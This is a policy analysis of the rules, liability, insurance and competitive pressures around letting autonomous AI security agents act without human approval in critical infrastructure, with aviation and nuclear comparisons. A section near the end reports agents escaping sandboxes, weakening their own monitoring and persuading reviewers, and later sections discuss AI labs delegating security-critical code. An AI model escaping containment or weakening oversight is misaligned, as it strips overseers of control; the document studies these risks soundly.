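On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain for governments, infrastructure operators and companies that build or use agents. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise making sure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself.

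The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent takes them. They also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask, but an intruder at a utility could carry on all night while the agent waits for an answer.

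The agencies don't define "low-risk". On a strict reading, no security agent qualifies, because defending a network requires access to critical systems. On a looser reading, locking one clerk's account for two hours is low-risk even though the login system is critical. The looser reading fits the rest of the document better, since the agencies also recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in steps. They present their caution as temporary, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

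The agencies' advice came after many organisations had started using agents. It opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. The accounts differ mainly because the paper counts only systems that choose among responses and act without a person's authorisation, while the agencies count any agent, including one that drafts reports.

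The earlier document, dated 3 December 2025, covers operational technology and was written by nine agencies from the same five countries plus Germany and the Netherlands. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The warning concerns physical safety, so it applies to decisions about pump pressure but not about staff accounts.

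The nine agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. They add that people remain responsible for functional safety. They are less cautious about the office network (levels 4 and 5), where their examples of what systems do include autonomous defence of both IT and OT.

Neither document is binding. The first has a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. The second states that all actions taken under it are voluntary and that it does not override existing legal duties.

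### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human-oversight duty doesn't apply yet. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that safety components are those whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service.

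Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

None of this requires approval before each action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification systems, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators did not write a similar rule for water and power, so a human on the loop would probably satisfy the Act. Unattended operation is harder to defend, because nobody is there to override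 or stop the system.

Many security agents fall outside the high-risk rules. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, but excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only locks accounts and isolates computers is therefore probably not high-risk, however much damage its mistakes could do. It would probably become high-risk if a water utility let it adjust the pumps. If the supplier had never intended that use, the utility could also take on the supplier's legal duties, because the Act treats a user who changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider.

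The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

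A grace period extends the delay further. For a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, the Act applies only if the design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate final date. A privately owned utility that installs a pump agent in November 2027 could remain exempt from the oversight duty until the agent's design changes significantly. Suppliers often replace the underlying model, so it will matter a great deal whether that counts as a significant change.

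### Security rules for operators

Older security laws also apply to infrastructure operators. In the EU the main one is the NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. These organisations must control access to their systems, handle incidents and manage the risks from suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules.

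NIS2 requires people to decide how an organisation defends itself, but it does not require anyone to approve isolating a particular computer. Under its preamble, member states should also encourage the use of AI that improves the detection and prevention of attacks.

The directive matters more after a mistake, because an operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so an outage that the utility's own agent caused can count. But the operator doesn't have to report an unattended agent's mistake until someone notices it.

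The North American grid has stricter rules. The critical infrastructure protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind companies that own or run the high-voltage network. US regulators approved the first set in 2008, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. A company must authorise and document every change to the standard configuration of its more important control systems, including each security patch. The standard does not specify how, so an auditor might accept a standing authorisation for a narrow class of patches, or might want to see a person's name beside each one.

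NERC also requires a background check and training for individuals with access to these systems. It isn't obvious how a company would apply either requirement to an agent. Another NERC standard requires certified operators in the control rooms that run the grid in real time. The operators don't have to approve every action, and protective relays have always tripped without them.

These rules give companies little reason to remove people to work faster. NERC allows 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan some other protection, whereas the Swiss cyber security centre wants critical patches in place within 24 hours.

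For US water utilities, which NERC's standards don't cover, the closest thing to a ban on autonomous AI agents may be the rules on who can operate the plant. Federal guidelines from 1999 require certification for operating staff whose process control decisions affect the quality or quantity of water and so public health. They also require a certified operator to be available on every shift. These requirements reach utilities through state law, because states without a programme that meets the guidelines lose part of a federal grant.

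An AI agent can't hold an operator's certificate, so a state regulator could object if an agent set the pump pressure on its own. The utility would reply that automatic controllers have adjusted pumps for decades under a certified operator's supervision. That argument is good for a controller that follows fixed limits the operator chose, but weaker for an agent that chooses the pressure itself.

US rules on the cyber security of water systems are less extensive. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cyber security during their regular inspections of these systems, then withdrew the instruction in October after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

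### Governments that encourage autonomous defence

Britain's NCSC helped to write both sets of joint advice, and its own advice is similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agency advises organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. DIGIT reports that in August 2026 the agency recommended human oversight for riskier uses, combined with technical controls and named people responsible for the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this advice came in a blog post and that formal guidance will replace it.

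The same agency wants to build a national system of defensive agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a July 2026 plan in which one agent would probe a system for weaknesses while another defended it in real time, across government and critical infrastructure. The owners of each system would be in control, but Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC has set no timetable.

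The plan and the advice are compatible for now because the first stage mainly involves looking for weaknesses. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, automated repair comes next and containing breaches later. Containing a breach at a power company is not low-risk, non-sensitive work, so by that stage the NCSC will have to relax its advice or keep a person in the loop.

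The British government has tested frontier models on its own systems. Two pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026). The announcement omits the number of false leads and how much the models did without approval, so it supports using AI to look for flaws more than letting it act alone.

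In the same announcement, ministers said they would explore stronger protection against AI that evades human oversight, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules for essential services. They are also considering how operators could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Near-miss reports would help to reveal agents' mistakes that companies now keep quiet. The details are undecided, so operators have no new duty yet.

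US infrastructure operators can cite federal support for either adopting AI or holding back. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them to adopt AI tools for cyber defence, and CISA has since co-written the two documents that urge restraint.

Australia, Singapore and China also combine binding security law with softer rules for agents:

- Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 makes many operators, including large water suppliers, maintain a risk-management programme. The programme has to cover cyber hazards, but the operator chooses the controls. The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance on human oversight is for public bodies.
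- Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 binds the owners of designated critical systems. In January 2026 the government published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.
- China amended its Cybersecurity Law with effect from January 2026. The new text supports the use of AI to improve network protection and calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. It doesn't set out which of an agent's actions need a person's approval.

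The table compares the main sources.

| Source | Whom it binds, and since when | Where it calls for a person |
|---|---|---|
| OT principles (nine agencies) | Nobody; published December 2025 | Safety decisions and active control of equipment |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (six agencies) | Nobody; published May 2026 | Approval before high-impact actions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Someone able to oversee, override and stop the system |
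| NIS2 | Most medium-sized and large EU operators; national laws due October 2024 | Management approves and oversees security measures |
| NERC standards | Companies on the North American high-voltage grid; in stages since 2008 | Certified operators in control rooms; company authorises configuration changes |
| US water operator certification | Water systems, through state law; federal guidelines date from 1999 | Certified staff make process decisions that affect public health |
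| Singapore's agent framework | Nobody; published January 2026 | Approval at important checkpoints |

### Who pays for a mistake

A court can't make an AI agent pay damages, so a person or an organisation has to bear the loss, though it is harder to say which one. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* likewise concludes from the joint advice on agents that a human remains accountable for what an agent does.

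Suppose a security company runs an agent for a hospital. The agent mistakes a software update for ransomware and isolates the servers that hold patient records. The hospital loses $8 million in cancelled treatment and recovery work, and a patient is harmed because doctors can't see an allergy warning.

The patient would normally sue the hospital, which would then try to recover its losses from the security company. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $400,000 a year, it would bear $7.6 million of an $8 million loss. The security company may have a similar contract with the developer of the AI model that made the mistake, so the developer would probably bear little of the loss.

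The cap also reduces how much checking the security supplier will pay for. Suppose one isolation in 100,000 is a mistake of this size and a reviewer catches 80% of them. Each review then saves the hospital and supplier a combined $64 on average, well above the $25 it cost in the earlier example. But the supplier can lose at most $400,000, so the review saves it only $3.20. If the supplier decides whether a person approves each isolation, it will drop a check that the hospital would want to keep. The hospital can prevent this by writing the approval rule into the contract.

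Courts don't always enforce a cap on liability. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta's claim of gross negligence go ahead. If Delta proves it, the airline could recover more than the cap. In Britain, a company can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

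New EU rules will help the patient more than the hospital. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. No contract between the hospital and its suppliers can take away the injured person's right to compensation. But the directive covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so the hospital's contract will still govern its $8 million loss.

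Official advice can affect how courts decide such disputes. A judge deciding whether a hospital was careless will ask what a reasonable hospital would have done, and a document from six national agencies is an obvious place to look. A hospital that let an agent isolate its record servers without prior approval would have to explain why it ignored the agencies' advice. The document's disclaimers don't prevent this, because a claimant would cite it as evidence of good practice, not as law.

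A supplier's terms can also forbid an action. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. A supplier is unlikely to catch a customer who breaks such a rule, but it could use the breach to refuse compensation.

Customers can ask for their own terms. CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, to warn customers when they learn it may give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to leave operators in control of switching it off. A national grid company can probably insist on such terms, but a town's water utility usually has to sign the standard contract.

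### Damage across a border

Yazdinejad and colleagues examine a hypothetical case in which a defence system at an electrical substation detects malicious commands and, within milliseconds, isolates part of the network and blocks outside traffic. No person chooses those actions at the time, so if they disrupt a connected grid in another country, the operator, the software supplier, the engineers who set the limits and the substation's owner could each blame one of the others.

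A foreign company seeking compensation would need to find a court willing to hear the case, then show that the operator owed it a duty of care. Many courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to a stranger. International agreements offer little help. Yazdinejad and colleagues found that the G7 and OECD principles on AI set no working limits for automated defence. The UN's norms for cyberspace cover the conduct of states, but private companies would run most of these systems.

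The paper uses the term "governance latency gap" for cases where safe operation requires action faster than any procedure can authorise it. It proposes setting limits in advance, including the points at which a person must step in, keeping records that investigators can audit, and coordinating between operators in different countries. The gap is probably smaller for AI agents than the paper's example suggests, because fixed relays already provide the responses that a grid needs within milliseconds. Even in that example, current practice would let the system isolate network segments but require a person to authorise physical switching or changes to relay logic.

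Neighbouring grid operators can agree between themselves, without waiting for a treaty, which links an agent may cut, how quickly it must notify the other side and who pays. This doesn't work when the affected parties don't know each other. If a water utility's agent blocks a range of internet addresses to stop an attack, it may also cut off customers of a foreign hosting company that the utility has never heard of.

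A water utility may generally block traffic at its own firewall, but breaking into an attacker's server to stop an attack is generally a crime, whether a person or an AI agent issues the commands. The US has begun to make exceptions. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that creates a programme for authorised companies to act against foreign criminal groups under federal control, and that doesn't exclude AI agents. The programme covers offensive operations, so it doesn't give a water utility the right to send its defensive agent into other people's systems.

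### Insurance

Insurers could slow delegation by refusing to pay for agents' mistakes, and some have taken steps to do so. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities connected with AI, including agents. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

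Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. A firm that insures 5,000 companies can normally count on their accidents happening at different times. If all 5,000 use agents built on the same model, one faulty update could produce 5,000 claims in a day. Excluding AI agents from coverage protects the insurer from this even if each agent is very reliable, so exclusions are poor evidence that agents are dangerous.

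Claims for an agent's mistake would more often fall under cyber insurance than general liability insurance. Many cyber policies pay for accidental system failures as well as attacks, usually after a waiting period of several hours and above a deductible. These terms left much of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage uninsured. Parametrix, which insures against technology failures, estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, of which cyber insurance would cover 10% to 20%.

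An exclusion would therefore change nothing for the utility's small actions. Wrongly isolating three office computers cost $3,000, which the insurer would never have paid because the deductible was $50,000. The exclusion matters for a $2 million accident at the pumps. It would slow delegation most there, though the utility was already least likely to delegate that work because it has strong reasons to keep an operator in charge.

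Insurers have more influence through the questions on their application forms. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to protect its logins with a second authentication step. The company agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could similarly ask whether a person approves an agent's high-impact actions, and a utility that answered yes and then switched approval off could lose its cover.

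Insurers can also encourage automation. Many cyber insurers already expect customers to run software that detects and isolates infected computers, because quick containment makes claims smaller. There is little public evidence that any company has kept a human approver because of AI exclusions.

### Which rules would stop the utility's agent

The next table applies these rules to the three actions, assuming that the agent acts without prior approval.

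| Action | Binding rules | Joint advice | Contract and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a staff account | None of those above forbids it | Acceptable if the utility can show that the risk is low | Losses too small to matter |
| Isolate an office computer | None forbids it; a serious outage may need reporting under NIS2 | Acceptable for a clerk's computer; the engineers' computer probably needs approval | The utility bears most of a large loss |
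| Change a pump setting | In the US, operator certification may forbid it; in the EU, oversight duties from December 2027 | Advises against it | The supplier's terms may forbid it, and the insurer may exclude it |

The utility's limits let the agent cut the engineers' computer off from the pumps for 15 minutes without approval. The six agencies want high-impact actions approved first, and cutting off remote support to a pumping station could count as one. The utility could argue that a 15-minute cut has little impact. It should record that reasoning before it switches the permission on, because a court or an insurer may ask for it later.

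The law on letting an agent run the pumps is less strict than the advice. An EU utility could let an agent change the pressure today without breaching the AI Act's oversight duty. After December 2027, it could probably still do so if a trained operator were watching and able to intervene. A US utility would have to persuade its state regulator that the certified operator on shift was still making the decisions.

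## Whether competition will force organisations to delegate

The law leaves most organisations free to let a security agent act without approval, so the outcome depends largely on what their managers choose. Some researchers think competition will force managers to delegate, because an organisation that pays people to check its agents will lose out to one that doesn't. Others think that checking can be cheap, and that mistakes in high-stakes work cost more than the extra speed is worth.

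### The argument from competition

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that competition could push people out of the job of checking AI decisions. The 25 signatories include several of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and *Science* published the paper in May 2024. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents become faster and cheaper than human workers.
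2. Checking an agent's decisions still takes people, who are expensive.
3. An organisation that keeps checking is slower and dearer than a rival that has stopped.
4. To avoid losing to that rival, the organisation cuts its checks too.

The pressure to stop checking agents' work grows as agents get cheaper, even if the cost of checking doesn't rise. Suppose a person does a task for $60, and checking an agent's version costs $12. If the agent also costs $60, the check is 17% of the total. If the agent costs $1, the check is 92% of the total, and a manager looking for savings has almost nothing else to cut.

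Bengio and colleagues say only that companies, governments and armed forces "might be forced" to delegate. They want governments to prevent this by making developers prove that their systems are safe, and by being ready to restrict what AI may do on its own in important social roles. If a rule binds every competitor, nobody gains an advantage by cutting checks. Bengio and colleagues worry more about a permanent loss of control, because an AI system with harmful goals would not need to scheme for influence that organisations had already given it.

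### What the argument assumes

Competition can force an organisation to delegate only if a rival can take its customers. A town's water utility has no such rival, because residents can't switch to another supplier. But the utility may buy its security monitoring from companies that do compete, and competitive pressure can reach it through them.

Suppose two security companies bid for the utility's contract, and either company's agent would make 40 proposals a day. One company has analysts review each proposal for $5, which adds $73,000 a year to its price, and the other does no review. Without review, a $2 million accident happens once in 20 years on average, and reviewers would prevent four out of five such accidents. Leaving aside the cost of delay, review is worth $80,000 a year, slightly more than it costs. Yet about 77% of the cheaper company's customers have had no accident after five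 years, and to them the two services look equally safe.

If the utility could see the risk and bore the whole loss, it would pay for the reviewers, and the more careful company would win the contract. Competition alone removes only the checks that cost more than they save the people paying for them. Competition becomes dangerous when buyers can't see failures, or when the losses fall on outsiders, as they often do in security. Bengio and colleagues rely on the second condition when they describe firms leaving society "to deal with the consequences".

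These conditions hold more for some kinds of security work than for others. Customers soon hear about wrongly locked accounts, so a careless supplier gets a bad reputation, but customers may never learn of a wrongly closed alert. Competition is therefore likely to reduce the review of closed alerts more than any other kind of review.

### Lee's reply

The journalist Timothy B. Lee responds to Bengio and Hinton in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. He agrees that having people approve every step doesn't work. When he tested Claude Code, he often didn't understand the commands it asked him to approve, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. But he thinks organisations can get most of the benefit of agents and still keep control by supervising them much as they already supervise employees.

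An employer can't restrict an employee's access too tightly, because the employee does many different jobs in a week. An organisation can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains only what the task requires. Nobody has to watch the agent work. If the result is bad, the organisation deletes that copy and starts again.

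The result then goes through checks that software companies built for human programmers. The company runs automatic tests for faults, has an experienced developer read the change, releases it in stages, and can restore the previous version. Lee expects agents to make these checks cheaper, because agents are good at writing tests and programmers who write less code have more time to review it.

Outside software, people already split important decisions into a proposal, a review and the execution. An agent might one day design a factory in five minutes, but building it will still take months or years, so a week of review adds little to the total time. Review is useful however clever the agent is, because a chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she forgot to mention one of her goals.

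Lee argues that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already work much faster with less oversight, and have chosen not to. The people who sign off on their decisions face financial, legal and professional penalties for a bad one. He concedes that agents may nudge some of these organisations towards more risk, but finds it implausible that competition will force them to abandon human review.

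Much of this suits the utility, which can release patches in stages and have an engineer read a proposed firewall rule before it takes effect. It suits containment less well, because the agent has to act quickly and on the live network rather than in a sandbox. A week's review adds about 1% to an 18-month construction project, but a ten-minute approval takes up a third of the 29 minutes that an average criminal intruder needs to reach a second machine. For containment, tight limits on the agent's actions and quick reversal have to replace most of the review that Lee would do beforehand.

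The example of the banks is also weaker than it looks, because banks have kept their reviews at a time when human work made up most of the cost of a decision. They have not yet faced the situation in the $1 example, where review is nearly the whole cost.

### Why safety-critical uses spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also doubt that organisations will hand over control quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products on them, and changing how organisations work, which takes years. They argue that this last stage is especially slow in safety-critical work because a system that does well in tests can fail in ordinary use, and because regulators often have a say.

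One of their examples is a program from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly recognising patients doctors had already begun to treat.

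Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that carelessness can hurt a company commercially. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, the year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, is still in business.

The sepsis case also supports the other side. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the program when the outside researchers published their result in 2021. The program only advised doctors, and no regulator had to approve it first. An agent that sorts security alerts is in much the same position, and its mistakes are far harder to see than a car accident.

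Software also spreads faster than factories or cars. When Anthropic made automatic checking the default in Claude Code, replacing most requests for approval, users got the change without asking for it. A security vendor could make the same kind of change for thousands of customers with one update. The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is most likely where failures are public and someone outside the organisation has to give permission.

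### Agents that can defeat the limits

A reader commenting on the article at Understanding AI objects that Lee's methods fail against a sufficiently capable agent. Such an agent could break out of a sandbox or persuade a human reviewer to approve its plans. Persuasion doesn't require lying, since people may approve a plan after barely reading it if the agent's plans have been excellent for a year.

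Lee writes that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so he and the commenter disagree partly about how capable agents will become. The objection became less hypothetical in 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of restricted environments in July and September, and others weakened the monitoring that applied to them. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command without any persuasion.

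Other events of the year fit Lee's view better. Anthropic's models reached real companies because somebody had set up the tests wrongly, and Anthropic agrees that ordinary isolation would have prevented it. Several organisations also responded to failures by adding checks. Amazon brought back senior sign-off after outages, Britain's AI Security Institute suspended its riskiest cyber tests, and OpenAI paused training despite strong competition. Lee expects organisations to learn by trial and error in this way, but they can do so only when they discover the error and can recover from it.

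The objection applies more to software limits than to hardware limits such as the utility's one-way data link. A better model may find a flaw in a sandbox that the previous model missed, so an organisation that relies on Lee's methods has to retest its software limits with every new model.

### Fewer pilots in the cockpit

Aviation is a test of what happens when an industry wants to save on staff in safety-critical work. In the 1980s, automation took over the flight engineer's job on new airliners, which reduced the cockpit crew from three to two.

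Aircraft manufacturers have since asked Europe's regulator to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines this proposal. Flights with only one pilot might follow later. Some airlines were interested too. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on a reduced crew for long flights.

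The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted to know whether the arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten and colleagues, working under contract to the agency, drew on interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments. In the concept that they tested, the second pilot was away for up to 150 minutes. They found three main problems:

- If a pilot falls ill, a colleague in the next seat notices after about 90 seconds on average, according to a simulation study. The available sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
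- A pilot who has just woken can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. Most participants in one experiment found it hard to keep to a rule that the woken pilot must wait before helping.
- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. One pilot in the simulator chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, though they did not prove the idea unsafe. The manufacturers had not given them details of some of the cockpit systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so they could not count those systems in its favour. The expected savings were also doubtful. New equipment and training would cost money, and they expected no economic benefit from longer duty periods because they found no sign that regulators would relax the limits on pilots'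 working hours.

In June 2025 EASA decided that it could not recommend single-pilot operations without more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). Flying's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* says that progress depends on "smart cockpits" that take over more tasks and monitor the crew. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without the regulator's support, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may stay at the research stage for years.

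Cost pressure was therefore not enough to remove the second pilot. But European rules require two pilots on every large airliner, so keeping both doesn't put an airline at a disadvantage to its rivals. The case shows that a binding rule can hold against an industry's wishes, but it is weak evidence of what airlines would do without one. Most organisations that defend a computer network have no such rule, and nobody makes them show that an agent is as safe as the analyst it replaces. They also have a reason to remove people that airlines lack, because waiting for an analyst slows their response to an attack, while a second pilot doesn't slow the aircraft.

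### Reactors without operators on site

Staffing costs are a more serious problem for small nuclear reactors than for large ones. Suppose a plant must have five people on duty at all times, at $60 an hour each. That costs about $2.6 million a year. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, it adds 33 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a five-megawatt reactor, it adds $67, which could make the electricity too expensive to sell.

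Developers of such microreactors have told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that they want to run them remotely or with no operator at all. The NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a staff document, distinguishes remote from autonomous operation. In remote operation, people outside the site control the reactor, and perhaps several other reactors too. An autonomous plant runs and keeps itself safe without an operator, even if communications fail and equipment breaks down. Some developers also want a fire brigade of fewer than the usual five people, because they expect few or no staff on site.

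The NRC has moved towards the developers' position. American Action Forum reports that a new licensing rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. It creates a category for plants that meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these plants can use operators who hold a general licence instead of the individually licensed operators that older rules require. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the rule also allows some remote work and smaller staffs.

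A second rule, Part 57, would go further. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed it on 1 May for reactors whose accidents would do little harm. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* explains that applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. In return, a reactor would have to meet risk-based entry criteria, and its owner would need a cybersecurity programme suited to the harm an attack could do. Power Magazine adds that the NRC could then focus its analysis on the worst accident imaginable.

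The NRC expects the whole rule, of which staffing is only one part, to save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how much weight it gives to future savings. A presidential order required a final version by 23 November 2026. The rule was still a proposal in late October, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change completed under the order. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that the rule's success will depend partly on its assumptions about remote and autonomous operation.

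Here the pressure worked through the regulator. Congress and the president told the NRC to license small reactors faster, and the agency rewrote its requirements. So a rule that binds every competitor protects human oversight only as long as the government wants to keep the rule.

Even so, the NRC asks for evidence that few security agents could supply. A small reactor may qualify because its design limits the harm, for example by cooling itself when everything else fails. How well its software runs it matters less. The utility's pressure switch protects its pumps in a similar, more modest way. An office network has no equivalent, and no agency examines the worst case before a company lets an agent defend one.

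### AI companies

AI companies come closest to meeting all the conditions of the competition argument. They compete to release better models, customers cannot see much of their internal work, and a serious loss of control would harm people far outside the company. They also have the most capable agents and the staff to use them.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks in Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* how strongly such a company would be drawn to let agents write its security-critical code. This includes the software that assigns jobs to computers, keeps those jobs apart and directs network traffic. The company could instead treat agents like ordinary researchers, who use these systems but can't change them. Shlegeris sees several reasons why it might not:

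- **Scarce computing power.** Human researchers work in separate software environments, which waste some computing power but save the researchers time. In the scenario Shlegeris considers, the company has seven times as much computing power but roughly 10,000 times as much coding labour. Each worker then has about a thousandth of the computing power, and the company may give up some of that separation to save it.
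- **New hardware.** Some recent network equipment is programmable, so installing it can mean writing new security-critical code.
- **Speed.** Agents might rewrite existing code to run much faster. Shlegeris guesses that most of the gains in training would come from code that isn't security-critical.
- **Security itself.** A company that fears hidden flaws in bought software may want agents to rewrite all of it quickly.

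But cheap AI labour also makes tighter control easier. Agents can work under detailed permission rules that would exasperate human engineers, so a company could impose stricter ones. Shlegeris is "quite unsure" how strong the overall pressure to delegate would be.

The delay caused by review would probably cost a company more than the reviewers' wages. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and an agent rewrites the job-assigning software to save 5% of that. Each week of review postpones $9.6 million in savings, while a hundred reviewers paid $500,000 a year each add only about $1 million a week. A one-week review would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $1.1 billion loss by one percentage point. The theft of a leading model could plausibly cost that much, but a company that considered only the postponed savings would skip the review.

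So far at least one leading company has kept some human review. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and systems submitted to add to its software. The agent works in temporary virtual machines without access to the keys for live systems, and a person reviews each change before it is added. This is close to what Lee recommends, and Anthropic is in the industry where competition should have the strongest effect. But Clinton is Anthropic's deputy security chief, writing for customers, and gives no figures on how closely reviewers read the code or how much of it is security-critical.

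### Delegation without a decision

Competition works through managers who decide to cut costs. Agents can also gain authority when no manager has decided anything.

Delegation can happen without approval when staff adopt agents that the security team has refused. Clinton warns that refusing agents leads to "shadow adoption", in which nobody records what the agents do and there is usually no way to switch them off. He thinks employees go around the security team mostly because the approved route is slow. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when security teams approve them, but the SANS survey that Zeltser cites also found that informal use without any policy was common.

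Suppose the utility bans security agents, and an administrator connects a personal one to his own account to help with night-time alerts. The agent has all of his access rights, and none of the utility's limits apply to it. If it can isolate all 400 office computers at once, its worst mistake would do more damage than the combined worst mistakes of a hundred approved agents, each limited to three computers. A ban therefore has to be very effective to be safer than a well-limited agent. The utility could make its ban more effective by blocking unknown agents from its network, and give administrators less reason to break it by offering an approved tool that only reads alerts.

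Exceptions can have the same effect more slowly. During a malware outbreak, the utility raises its agent's limit from three isolations an hour to ten, and nobody lowers it afterwards. A month later, an analyst stops requiring review for a type of alert that has always been a false alarm. Each change is sensible, but nobody tracks their combined effect. If the utility exempts one in 20 of the actions still under review each month, after two years people review only 29% of the original number. Lee's blanket permissions for Claude Code began the same way, with commands he was tired of approving.

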